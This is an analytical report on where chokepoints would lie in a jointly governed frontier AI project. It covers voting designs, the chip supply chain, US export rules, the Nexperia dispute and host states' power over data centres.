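# Potential Chokepoints Inside a Jointly Run Frontier AI Project

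## What a joint frontier AI project is and what makes a chokepoint

A joint frontier AI project, or joint project for short, is one that several governments own and oversee together to build the most capable AI systems. The participating states are its members. No such project exists, but researchers have published several designs, most of which borrow from older shared ventures such as the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the satellite organisation Intelsat. They usually argue that frontier AI will soon cost more than most countries can pay, and that one government controlling it alone would alarm the others.

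Even when members share ownership of a project, one of them may control something the others need, such as the supply of chips or the building where the chips run, and may threaten to withhold it. A chokepoint is a point in a network where one actor can cut others off from something they need and cannot soon replace. Where a joint project's chokepoints would be depends on how an AI model is made.

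### From chips to answers

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers. Finding good values for those numbers takes far more arithmetic than ordinary computers can manage, so developers use specialised chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of that capacity, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it, using lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) from ASML in the Netherlands and other supplies from Japan and South Korea.

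The chips sit in data centres, which provide power, cooling and fast connections between them. "Compute" commonly means the chips and data centres together, as well as the processing they supply. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

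During training, the chips adjust the network's numbers over weeks or months until it predicts its training data well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model without repeating the training. Running the model to get answers or work from it is called inference. It continues for as long as anybody uses the model and takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half for inference and the rest for research and training. A project that had enough compute to train a model but none left for inference could hardly use the model.

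*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that training and inference also have different economics. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, while the cost of inference rises with the number of users in each country. Governments therefore have a strong reason to pool their money for training and a much weaker one to pool inference. The paper projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

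*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), says that no state except the United States and China can realistically buy independence at every step, however much it spends. Even for the United States, that seems optimistic, since it relies on foreign suppliers for chips and lithography machines.

### Three designs

The most specific design is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in January 2026 in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He offers the plan as unfinished work and expects many of the details to be wrong. Its terms are these:

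- There are nine founding members, meaning members with special rights under the treaty: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- The United States holds 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. A further 10% is for all countries "in good standing", which includes non-members that agree not to train frontier models of their own. Later members, companies among them, can buy the remaining 23% in stages.
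- Votes follow equity, except that companies get no votes.
- Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include the choice of company to build the AI, the principles the AI must follow, deployment, and any release of the weights.
- Half of the compute is on US soil and half on the soil of other founders. Leaders of all the founding states have access to off-switches for the data centres, and each founder holds a part of the encrypted weights.

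With 52% of the votes, the United States can pass any ordinary decision alone. A major decision needs 66.7%, which the other holders cannot reach without the United States because together they have only 48%. The United States needs another 14.7 points to pass one. The other eight founders have 15, so all nine founders voting together would clear the threshold by a third of a point. If the eight divided their 15 points evenly, each would have just under 1.9, and the United States would need votes from later members whenever one of the eight did not support a major decision.

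The condition that two thirds of the founders agree is in MacAskill's main text but missing from the draft treaty in his appendix, and the omission could matter a good deal. The remaining 23% of shares go on sale in stages, and some will go to companies that cannot vote. If only government-held shares count, the total on the first day is 77 points, of which the United States holds 52, or 67.5%. Without the founders' condition, it could then pass even major decisions alone until other governments had bought more than one point of the 23. MacAskill's summary refers to "52% of votes", which suggests that he counts all the shares. Under either count, the founders' condition is the stronger protection, because it requires the United States to win over five of the other eight founders however the shares are distributed.

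MacAskill took the pattern from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the figures. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and under the original terms its share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of those decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The allies later won better terms, which capped the American share at 40% from 1973.

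Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, envisions a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and expects hardly any voting. He considers unanimity, one vote per state, and votes in proportion to money, and finds that each risks either gridlock or an outvoted United States. He thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and inform or consult its allies. Allies could protect themselves by objecting or leaving, which he calls "voice" and "exit" after the economist Albert Hirschman. The clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run their security. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, which places partner countries in tiers according to what they pay. Members might use the finished model through an API, which lets them send requests to a model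 on somebody else's computers, or the project might send the weights to licensed bodies in each member state. These options differ greatly for an ally worried about a cutoff, though Belfield compares them mostly on security and efficiency.

In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues for a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI that cannot keep up with the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of world AI compute at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the EU share at 5%. These percentages are rough because they come from a dataset of known clusters, whose American, Chinese and other G7 figures add up to only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a small part of the world total in the Stanford report. The partnership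 would have a few core sites, fewer than it has members, and might link data centres across borders for some of the work. The blueprint has no voting formula. It calls for quick decisions under the oversight of member states and leaves the rest to the founders.

### What votes leave out

Somebody has to carry out a board's vote. Suppose that two thirds of the board of "Intelsat for AGI" vote to stop a training run in Texas, and the US government wants it to continue. The technicians live under American law, the electricity comes from American utilities, and the police at the gate are American. The United States is the host state here, meaning the state on whose territory a given data centre, office or company lies, and a host state can ignore a vote in a way that a distant member cannot. MacAskill justifies both the off-switches and the split weights as protection against American defection,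 and his example is the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

Physical control can also favour countries with few or no votes. The Netherlands would have only a percentage point or two of the vote on MacAskill's board, yet it hosts ASML. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, would have no founder's seat because MacAskill wants to leave open the possibility of China joining. He lists threats that could bring the United States into such a project, including the semiconductor countries refusing to supply chips and lithography machines and banning their citizens from working for American AI projects, neither of which would require a board vote.

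The bridge powers' plan removes American votes but leaves much of the American leverage in place. According to its notes, sufficient computing power means, in practice, chips from US companies, and the timetable assumes that those chips keep coming. The plan would have members avoid compute that foreigners own or host, but their data centres would still depend on US chips.

Intelsat shows that a country can keep running a joint project after its share of the vote is cut. An American company, COMSAT, ordered the first satellite before the other countries had signed anything, and it managed the system day to day for Intelsat's first fifteen years. Intelsat took over management only by 1979, well after the allies had cut the American vote. MacAskill's plan deliberately divides the work in a similar way. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving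 other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States run the rest.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, gives the standard account of how this kind of control turns into power. Farrell and Newman argue that global networks of money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are and a central hub is cheaper to use than a web of separate links. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a hub has to be located somewhere, and the state with authority over it can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else.

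Their main case is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments across borders. It is an uncomfortable precedent for a joint project because it was itself jointly governed, and its founders set it up to avoid depending on a rival bank's system. In the early 1970s, First National City Bank of New York was promoting its own messaging system. Other American and European banks responded in 1973 by founding SWIFT as a cooperative, headquartered near Brussels. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

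SWIFT resisted government requests for its data through the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a mirror copy of its records in a data centre in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly searched the records for terrorist finance. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure and itself worried about Iran's nuclear programme, prohibited messaging services to listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. In 2018 the United States threatened sanctions, and SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions even though the EU objected. The banks' votes inside the cooperative made no difference in any of these cases, and European jurisdiction over the headquarters did not prevent the 2018 disconnections.

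According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub in this way only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. Their second case, the internet, shows why jurisdiction alone is not enough. Much of the world's traffic ran through American companies, and American agencies could collect data from it. But Washington had committed itself to keeping the internet free of government control, and it had few legal tools to make those companies shut other countries out. For AI, these institutions seem to be changing. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, and the company withdrew both from everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the episode, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*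 (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export control law.

Farrell and Newman wrote against an older, more hopeful view from Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that interdependence usually runs both ways and that lopsided networks even out as new hubs appear. Nye added that states hesitate to attack systems they themselves rely on. A joint project seems to fit this view, since the Dutch, the Koreans and the Americans would each hold something the others lack. Events have also moved partly in that direction. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later essay by Farrell, describes a United States that now has to defend itself against other powers' chokepoints. But mutual threats fall short of the restraint Nye hoped for. Two members who can each hurt the other are also evenly matched only if the harm arrives at about the same speed, and a member who can switch off a service this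 afternoon has a large advantage over one whose embargo will be felt in two years.

### Four questions for every chokepoint

How much leverage a particular point gives depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Who can deny it? The answer may be a government, a company, or a government that can give orders to a company.
2. How soon does the denial hurt?
3. How long does substitution take? Substitution time is the time that those cut off need to replace what they have lost.
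4. What does denial cost the denier?

The answers about time should be considered together. Suppose a project can carry on for six months after its chip deliveries stop, but needs thirty months to find another source. It then faces twenty-four months of harm, during which the denier can bargain. If finding a new source took only four months, the threat would be nearly empty. Stockpiles delay the harm and spare suppliers speed up substitution, and a month gained from either shortens the period of harm by a month.

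*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, uses similar criteria to judge how exposed a country is, namely concentration of supply, availability of substitutes, the cost of switching and the time to replace. One of its examples, the British cloud computing market, shows why the existence of substitutes may help little. Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80% of the revenue, and although there are other providers, fewer than 1% of customers switch in a year.

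Those criteria describe the side that depends on the chokepoint. The denier's own losses also matter, because they determine whether anyone will believe the threat. Some are immediate, such as lost sales or the loss of whatever the other members supply in return. Others come later, when the targets build alternatives to the hub. Germany worked on wireless before the First World War, when Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables. The German foreign minister began to talk about European payment channels after the American threats of 2018. Because a chokepoint loses value with use, a government that expects to need one badly in five years has a reason not to use it today.

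### Copies, stocks, flows and people

The answers differ so much from point to point mainly because a joint project needs different kinds of things. Weights, for example, can be copied. Once a member has a complete copy, nobody can take it back by refusing further deliveries. Sim and colleagues note that access to openly released models can't be retracted either. A member can therefore be denied the weights only before it has a copy. After that, the only hold over the member comes from the compute it needs to run the model and from the model becoming outdated as newer ones appear.

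Installed chips keep working after the manufacturer stops shipping new ones, so an embargo has no immediate effect on them. The danger comes from the host state, which can seize the building or cut the power, and the owners could not quickly move a hundred thousand chips to another country.

New chips are a flow, and a member that stops receiving them can still use the ones it has, so the harm is slow at first but becomes severe. According to Stanford HAI, world AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace continued, a member that added no chips would have 30% of its former share of the world total after one year and about 9% after two. Inference from somebody else's data centre is also a flow, but it can stop within the hour and leaves the member no stock to fall back on. An ordinary business can often switch to another model the same day. The members of a joint project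 would find that harder, because they would presumably have joined to get a model better than the ones on sale.

People fit none of these descriptions. A state can refuse them a visa or a security clearance, or forbid its own citizens to take part, but it cannot store them, and what they know leaves with them. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the bridge powers' position, because it includes people from those countries who have already moved to California. But it does suggest that many of the people an American-hosted project would rely on may hold foreign passports, and a researcher the host state turns away can go to work for a rival.

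## Chip supply

Making an AI chip requires companies in at least six countries, and at several steps a single company has no serious competitor. A joint project would be a customer at the end of this supply chain. The United States is best placed to cut off the project's supply, but it cannot make the chips without Taiwanese, Dutch, Japanese, Korean and German companies.

### From design software to server

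Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which places billions of transistors and checks that the circuit will work. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group, together hold roughly three quarters of this market. Nvidia leads in designing AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts its market share at about 70% and forecasts a decline, because Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all funding their own chips. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives Nvidia a higher share, 92%, but for a different market, plug-in graphics boards.

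Nvidia owns no factories, so TSMC manufactures the chips it designs. According to Negele and colleagues, TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced processors. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds up a chip in layers over several months. The finest layers require lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own and failed. ASML relies on two German companies, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, and on its American division, Cymer, for the light source. One Trumpf laser has 457,329 parts. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals for EUV printing and the machines that spread them on the silicon, while American companies make much of the etching and inspection equipment.

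Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. South Korea's SK Hynix had more than half of this market in 2025. Its main rivals are Samsung, also South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a common base. TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips. Foxconn and other Taiwanese manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, which data-centre operators install.

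| Step | Leading firm | Home state | Share | First effect if it refuses to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens: Germany) | About three quarters together | The next chip design comes late |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | About 70% | Deliveries to the customer stop |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | Fabs cannot expand |
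| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced processors | Chip output falls within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | More than half | Finished processors wait for memory |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most AI chips | Processors and memory pile up unjoined |
| Servers | Foxconn | Taiwan | About 40%, by its own estimate | Buyers turn to other assemblers |

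### How a state stops supply

Governments ordinarily cut off supply through export licensing. A government lists a type of product, forbids companies to ship it to certain places or buyers without permission, and then refuses permission. Every state in the table can do this to companies on its territory.

The United States can also control sales by companies elsewhere, through its foreign direct product rule. As Negele and colleagues explain, a foreign-made item comes under American jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of equipment derived from them. Suppose a French company designs a powerful AI chip with Cadence software, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the buyer is in Brazil. The seller needs an American licence, even though the chip has never been in the United States and no American company is selling it. Since almost every fab uses American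 tools, the rule covers the great majority of the world's advanced chips and of the equipment that makes them. The United States has also offered allies exemptions from the rule in return for adopting similar controls.

A supplier can also refuse to service equipment it has already sold. In October 2022 a new US rule barred Americans from helping advanced chip plants in China, and American equipment makers pulled their engineers out within days. Chip plants are very exposed to this because their machines need constant adjustment and a steady supply of parts. Data centres are less exposed. Without software updates or spare parts, an AI server falls behind and gradually loses chips to failure, but most of it keeps working.

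### American rules in late 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. A short list of close partners, including every founding member in MacAskill's plan, would have been exempt from the limits on quantity. Most countries would have faced those limits, including more than half the members of the EU, several of them NATO allies.

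On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Industry and allied governments had protested, so the backlash from denying chips to allies does restrain Washington. But Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that the episode showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute. She notes that even close allies have begun to call for non-American AI compute.

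The formal withdrawal came only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. The new rule removes the worldwide licence requirement but still requires licences for countries that the United States treats as security risks, including China. It also requires them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States can still ship to their own data centres in those five countries without a licence if they report the shipments. A jointly owned project headquartered elsewhere would need a licence for a site in Malaysia, even though Microsoft could supply its own site there without one.

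None of the other eight founders in MacAskill's plan needs a licence for advanced chips today, but they have little assurance beyond that. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips keeps its worldwide scope, so a chip shipped to Germany is under American jurisdiction even though it needs no licence. The Commerce Secretary can add any country to the licence list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, without a vote by Congress or a joint project's board. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system.

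The United States can restrict how a chip is used even after delivery. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the United States did not count remote use of a chip abroad as an export until this November. Now a data centre anywhere that uses covered chips needs a licence before it provides significant computing power to an organisation with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Linked data centres count together. The Forethought plan encourages China to join, but under this rule the United States could refuse a licence and so prevent a Chinese member from making any serious use of the project's computers, including those in Germany or Japan.

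The direction of policy is also hard to predict. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased limits on some chip sales to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Ten months later the bureau restricted China's access to chips in other countries. A joint project planning three years ahead would have to allow for changes this large.

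### The arithmetic of a cutoff

Unless somebody can disable installed chips remotely, the harm from a cutoff depends on how fast the project had planned to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, a reasonable guide to the growth a frontier project would plan.

Suppose a joint project has one million H100-equivalents and plans to quadruple that number every year, but deliveries stop. After one year, it still has one million, which is 25% of the four million it planned to have. After two years, it has about 6% of the planned sixteen million. In general, if planned capacity multiplies by *g* each year, the project has 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> of its planned capacity after *t* years.

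| Planned growth per year | Basis | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6× | World compute capacity, latest year | 38% | 15% |
| 4× | OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | 25% | 6% |
| 5× | Upper estimate for frontier training runs | 20% | 4% |

The first rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026. It may be the most realistic for later years, because Epoch AI expects the leading developers to use a growing share of the world's chips until they can grow no faster than total chip production. If deliveries stop, a project that could only have grown by a factor of 2.6 a year loses less than one that could have grown faster.

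Chips already on their way slightly reduce the effect of a cutoff. If installation takes three months, the last shipments keep adding capacity for a quarter after the cutoff. At fourfold annual growth, the project then has 35% of its intended capacity after one year and 9% after two, compared with 25% and 6.3% if no chips were on their way. Breakdowns have a smaller effect. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the 25% would fall only to 24% and the 6.3% to 5.6%. Withholding spare parts from a data centre that is already getting no new chips therefore adds very little in the first two years.

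These percentages measure the project's position against its plan, and its models can improve even as it falls far behind. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. If the project kept up with new methods, after two years its chips could do what would have taken eight times as many at the start. Its rivals would have the same methods and many more chips. A member that mainly wants a good model for its hospitals and ministries might tolerate falling behind them, but a project meant to stay ahead of everybody else, as MacAskill's is, would fail within about a year.

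### What the other suppliers could withhold

The Forethought plan gives the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding seats because they have "hard power" over chips. MacAskill concedes that an embargo against the United States looks far-fetched today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could leave them powerless. He adds that their demands would be modest, so the threat might not have to be very credible. American analysts also take US dependence on foreign chip suppliers seriously. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) names the resilience of lithography as one of only two areas of cooperation with Europe that are worthwhile in all four of the AI futures she considers.

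Most of these embargoes would take effect slowly. If ASML stopped shipping EUV machines, TSMC could keep using the ones in its fabs, so chip production would continue but not expand as planned. Refusing to service the machines would disrupt production much sooner. Of the four countries, South Korea may be able to disrupt supply fastest, because new processors continually need memory and Micron could not soon make up the shortfall. Germany's embargo would be the most awkward to impose, because it would have to stop Zeiss and Trumpf from supplying a Dutch company inside the EU's single market, which would be hard to do lawfully.

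Dutch restrictions on servicing ASML's machines would also be hard to target at one country. American export licences are specific to a destination, so Washington can cut off one country and keep supplying its neighbour. But TSMC makes chips for customers worldwide, mostly in Taiwan, and if ASML's engineers stopped going there, the Dutch would lose their own supply along with the Americans. American companies would be hurt most, since they buy most of the chips, but a joint project would be hurt too. This may change as chip production moves to the United States, because ASML could refuse to service the machines in Arizona while keeping those in Taiwan running.

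The United States could also retaliate against a country that withheld supplies. Negele and colleagues treat a Dutch refusal to supply or service TSMC as an extreme scenario and doubt that Europe could sustain it. ASML depends on Cymer and on a large American staff, US law reaches both, and refusing service might itself violate the foreign direct product rule. Europe also relies on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy, while export controls inside the EU remain mostly national, so the Dutch government would face much of the pressure alone. South Korea has a similar problem, because Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring American tools into their large memory plants in China.

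None of the four states has so far used its place in the chip supply chain against the United States. American pressure, by contrast, led the Dutch government to block exports of EUV machines to China and later to restrict some older machines too.

The other founders' leverage is probably greatest before the project begins, when the United States still wants something from them. MacAskill suggests offering it priority access to chips, and perhaps promising to sell the best ones only to the project. But these promises would give up the founders' power to withhold chips, which they would need if the United States later broke the agreement. Any such promises should therefore depend on American compliance and be renewed every year or so, since long commitments would mostly benefit the United States. A slow embargo would be a poor response to a sudden cutoff, but it could still deter the United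 States from taking over the project for good, because a government planning to run AGI alone for a decade would need new machines and memory throughout.

### Nexperia, 2025 to 2026

A dispute over much cheaper chips shows what happens when two governments each control part of one company's production. Nexperia, a Dutch firm owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple components that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. Its main plants in Hamburg and Manchester produce the silicon wafers, and in 2025 about 70% of its output went to Dongguan in southern China for cutting and packaging.

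On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 emergency-supply law to give himself a veto over Nexperia's major decisions. He suspected the founder of Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, of moving technology and assets out of Europe. The United States had added to the pressure a day earlier by extending trade restrictions on blacklisted companies such as Wingtech to their subsidiaries. On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. A few days later an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee.

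The Dutch government had authority over Nexperia's head office and board, while the Chinese government had authority over the Dongguan plant where most of the chips were finished. China's control took effect faster because carmakers kept small stocks. By late October they were warning of shutdowns, and Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico. Nexperia's European side then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, but this could affect production only after the plant had used up the wafers it had. China began to allow exports again after the American and Chinese presidents met on 30 October. The Dutch were not at that meeting, which did much to end the emergency. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, about seven weeks after the emergency began.

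The company itself remains divided. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Dutch court has also granted an injunction that protects Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, over what China Daily calls "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch (*Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). A Chinese court has frozen $318 million of Nexperia's assets, although the company says its daily business will continue (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

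In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech has also lost heavily, with its share price down more than 70% this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). A joint project could not count on a court to restore its supply either, if the missing production step were in a country that refused to recognise the judgment. That step would also be far harder to replace than the packaging done in Dongguan, because many companies can package simple car chips.

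### Can supply be shared?

Building factories in several member states is the slowest remedy. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its first Japanese plant, in Kumamoto, took less than three years from groundbreaking, but it makes older kinds of chips. If a project started building when its deliveries stopped and took three years, it would by then have under 2% of its intended capacity if it had planned to grow fourfold a year, and about 6% at the slower rate of 2.6 times. Members would therefore have to build long before any dispute. Even then, the new fabs would need machines from ASML and tools from the United States, so they would mainly protect members against a war or an earthquake in Taiwan.

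A project that could run on both Nvidia's chips and Google's, known as TPUs, would be safe from a decision by Nvidia alone, but it would still depend on American companies and on TSMC. TPUs are now a real alternative to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which develops them with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Samsung and Intel could do some of the manufacturing, though, like TSMC, they use American tools. China's supply chain is the least exposed to Washington, but its capacity is still small. Negele and colleagues cite reports that Huawei made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, compared with roughly a million American ones that Chinese firms imported in 2024.

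A project that couldn't get new chips could rent existing ones, and large rentals have happened quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI also estimates in the same analysis that the five best-equipped AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves a large pool to rent from. Most of that pool belongs to American companies, though, so renting would help most in a shortage or a dispute with one supplier.

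Purchase guarantees also do not oblige the US government to issue export licences. Under the Forethought plan, governments would commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, so that Nvidia and TSMC could expand with less risk. That would be useful, since the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The agreement that Egan describes between Washington and the United Arab Emirates, which would allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, comes closer to what a joint project needs, because the promise comes from the government that could refuse a licence. The founders could write a standing export permission into the treaty, which the United States could then break only openly.

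Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe’s response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, recommend that Europe build data centres important enough to give it bargaining power, an approach they call "strategic indispensability". They think independence at every step is unrealistic while the chips come from elsewhere. The approach makes sense for a member with cheap electricity and fast planning permission, but the data centres would need several years of uninterrupted chip deliveries before they provided much bargaining power.

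Stockpiles are the most direct protection against a cutoff, but growth makes them expensive. A project that plans to grow fourfold a year needs a reserve as large as its installed stock of chips to stay on schedule through a six-month cutoff, and three times that for a full year. If it plans to grow 2.6-fold a year, it needs about 60% of its installed stock for six months and 160% for a year. Stockpiled chips also sit idle while newer ones surpass them, since the computing power that a dollar buys improves by around 30% a year.

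It would be better to install the reserve early, in the places most likely to be cut off. The project in the earlier example has a million H100-equivalents, half in the United States and half in other founding states, and grows fourfold a year. If every new chip went first to the sites outside the United States, those sites would reach their planned year-end capacity after about eight months, four months early. The American sites would receive no new chips in the meantime. Under MacAskill's voting rules, the order of deliveries would presumably be an ordinary decision, which the United States could block alone, so the other founders would have to settle it in the treaty.

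## The physical location of compute

If Washington stops issuing export licences, a chip already running in Germany keeps running, but the German government can send police to the building. Every data centre has a host state, so a project with machines in nine countries would have nine host states. A host can do harm within minutes, much faster than a supplier can by withholding new chips, but it often loses the use of the site too.

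### What a host state can do

The fastest way for the host to stop the computers is to cut their power. A large AI data centre draws as much electricity as a city, and some grids can already disconnect one in an emergency. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to install the equipment for this. Sites with their own gas turbines don't depend on the grid, but they still need a pipeline, which also runs through the host's territory. A training run would stop at once and lose the work done since its last saved copy. The host could restore power just as quickly, so a cut suits a short demonstration, but nobody, including the host, could use the computers until then.

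The host can also decide who enters the site. It might turn away foreign engineers and inspectors while letting its own citizens keep working. The machines would keep running, but the other members would no longer know what the machines were doing.

A host that seized the machines would get many chips, but to run them as a cluster it would also need the passwords, the software and people who know the system. Whether it also got the model would depend on how well the project had protected the weights from someone with physical access. A host that wants the site to keep working will therefore usually do better to leave everything in place and give orders to the company that runs it.

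The United States has a law well suited to this, the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Title I of the Act allows the president to require businesses to accept and prioritize contracts for materials and services as necessary for national defense. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress has gradually widened the definition of "national defense" to cover natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies.

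Suppose an American company runs a project site in Texas with 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the Defense Department places a priority order for 400,000 of them. The company must fill that order first, so the project's training continues on the remaining 100,000, at a fifth of its former speed at best. The project cannot recover damages from the company, because the Defense Production Act protects businesses that break other contracts to comply. A company that wilfully refuses risks only a $10,000 fine, but its managers could go to prison for up to a year.

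The government has already threatened an AI developer with this law. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive that he would invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the company held out and the government designated it a supply-chain risk instead, so no court had to decide how far the Act reaches. Lawfare stresses that the legal analysis depends on what the government demands. An order for existing computing capacity is probably easier to defend than an order to change a model's safeguards, because ordering capacity resembles the factory orders Congress had in mind in 1950.

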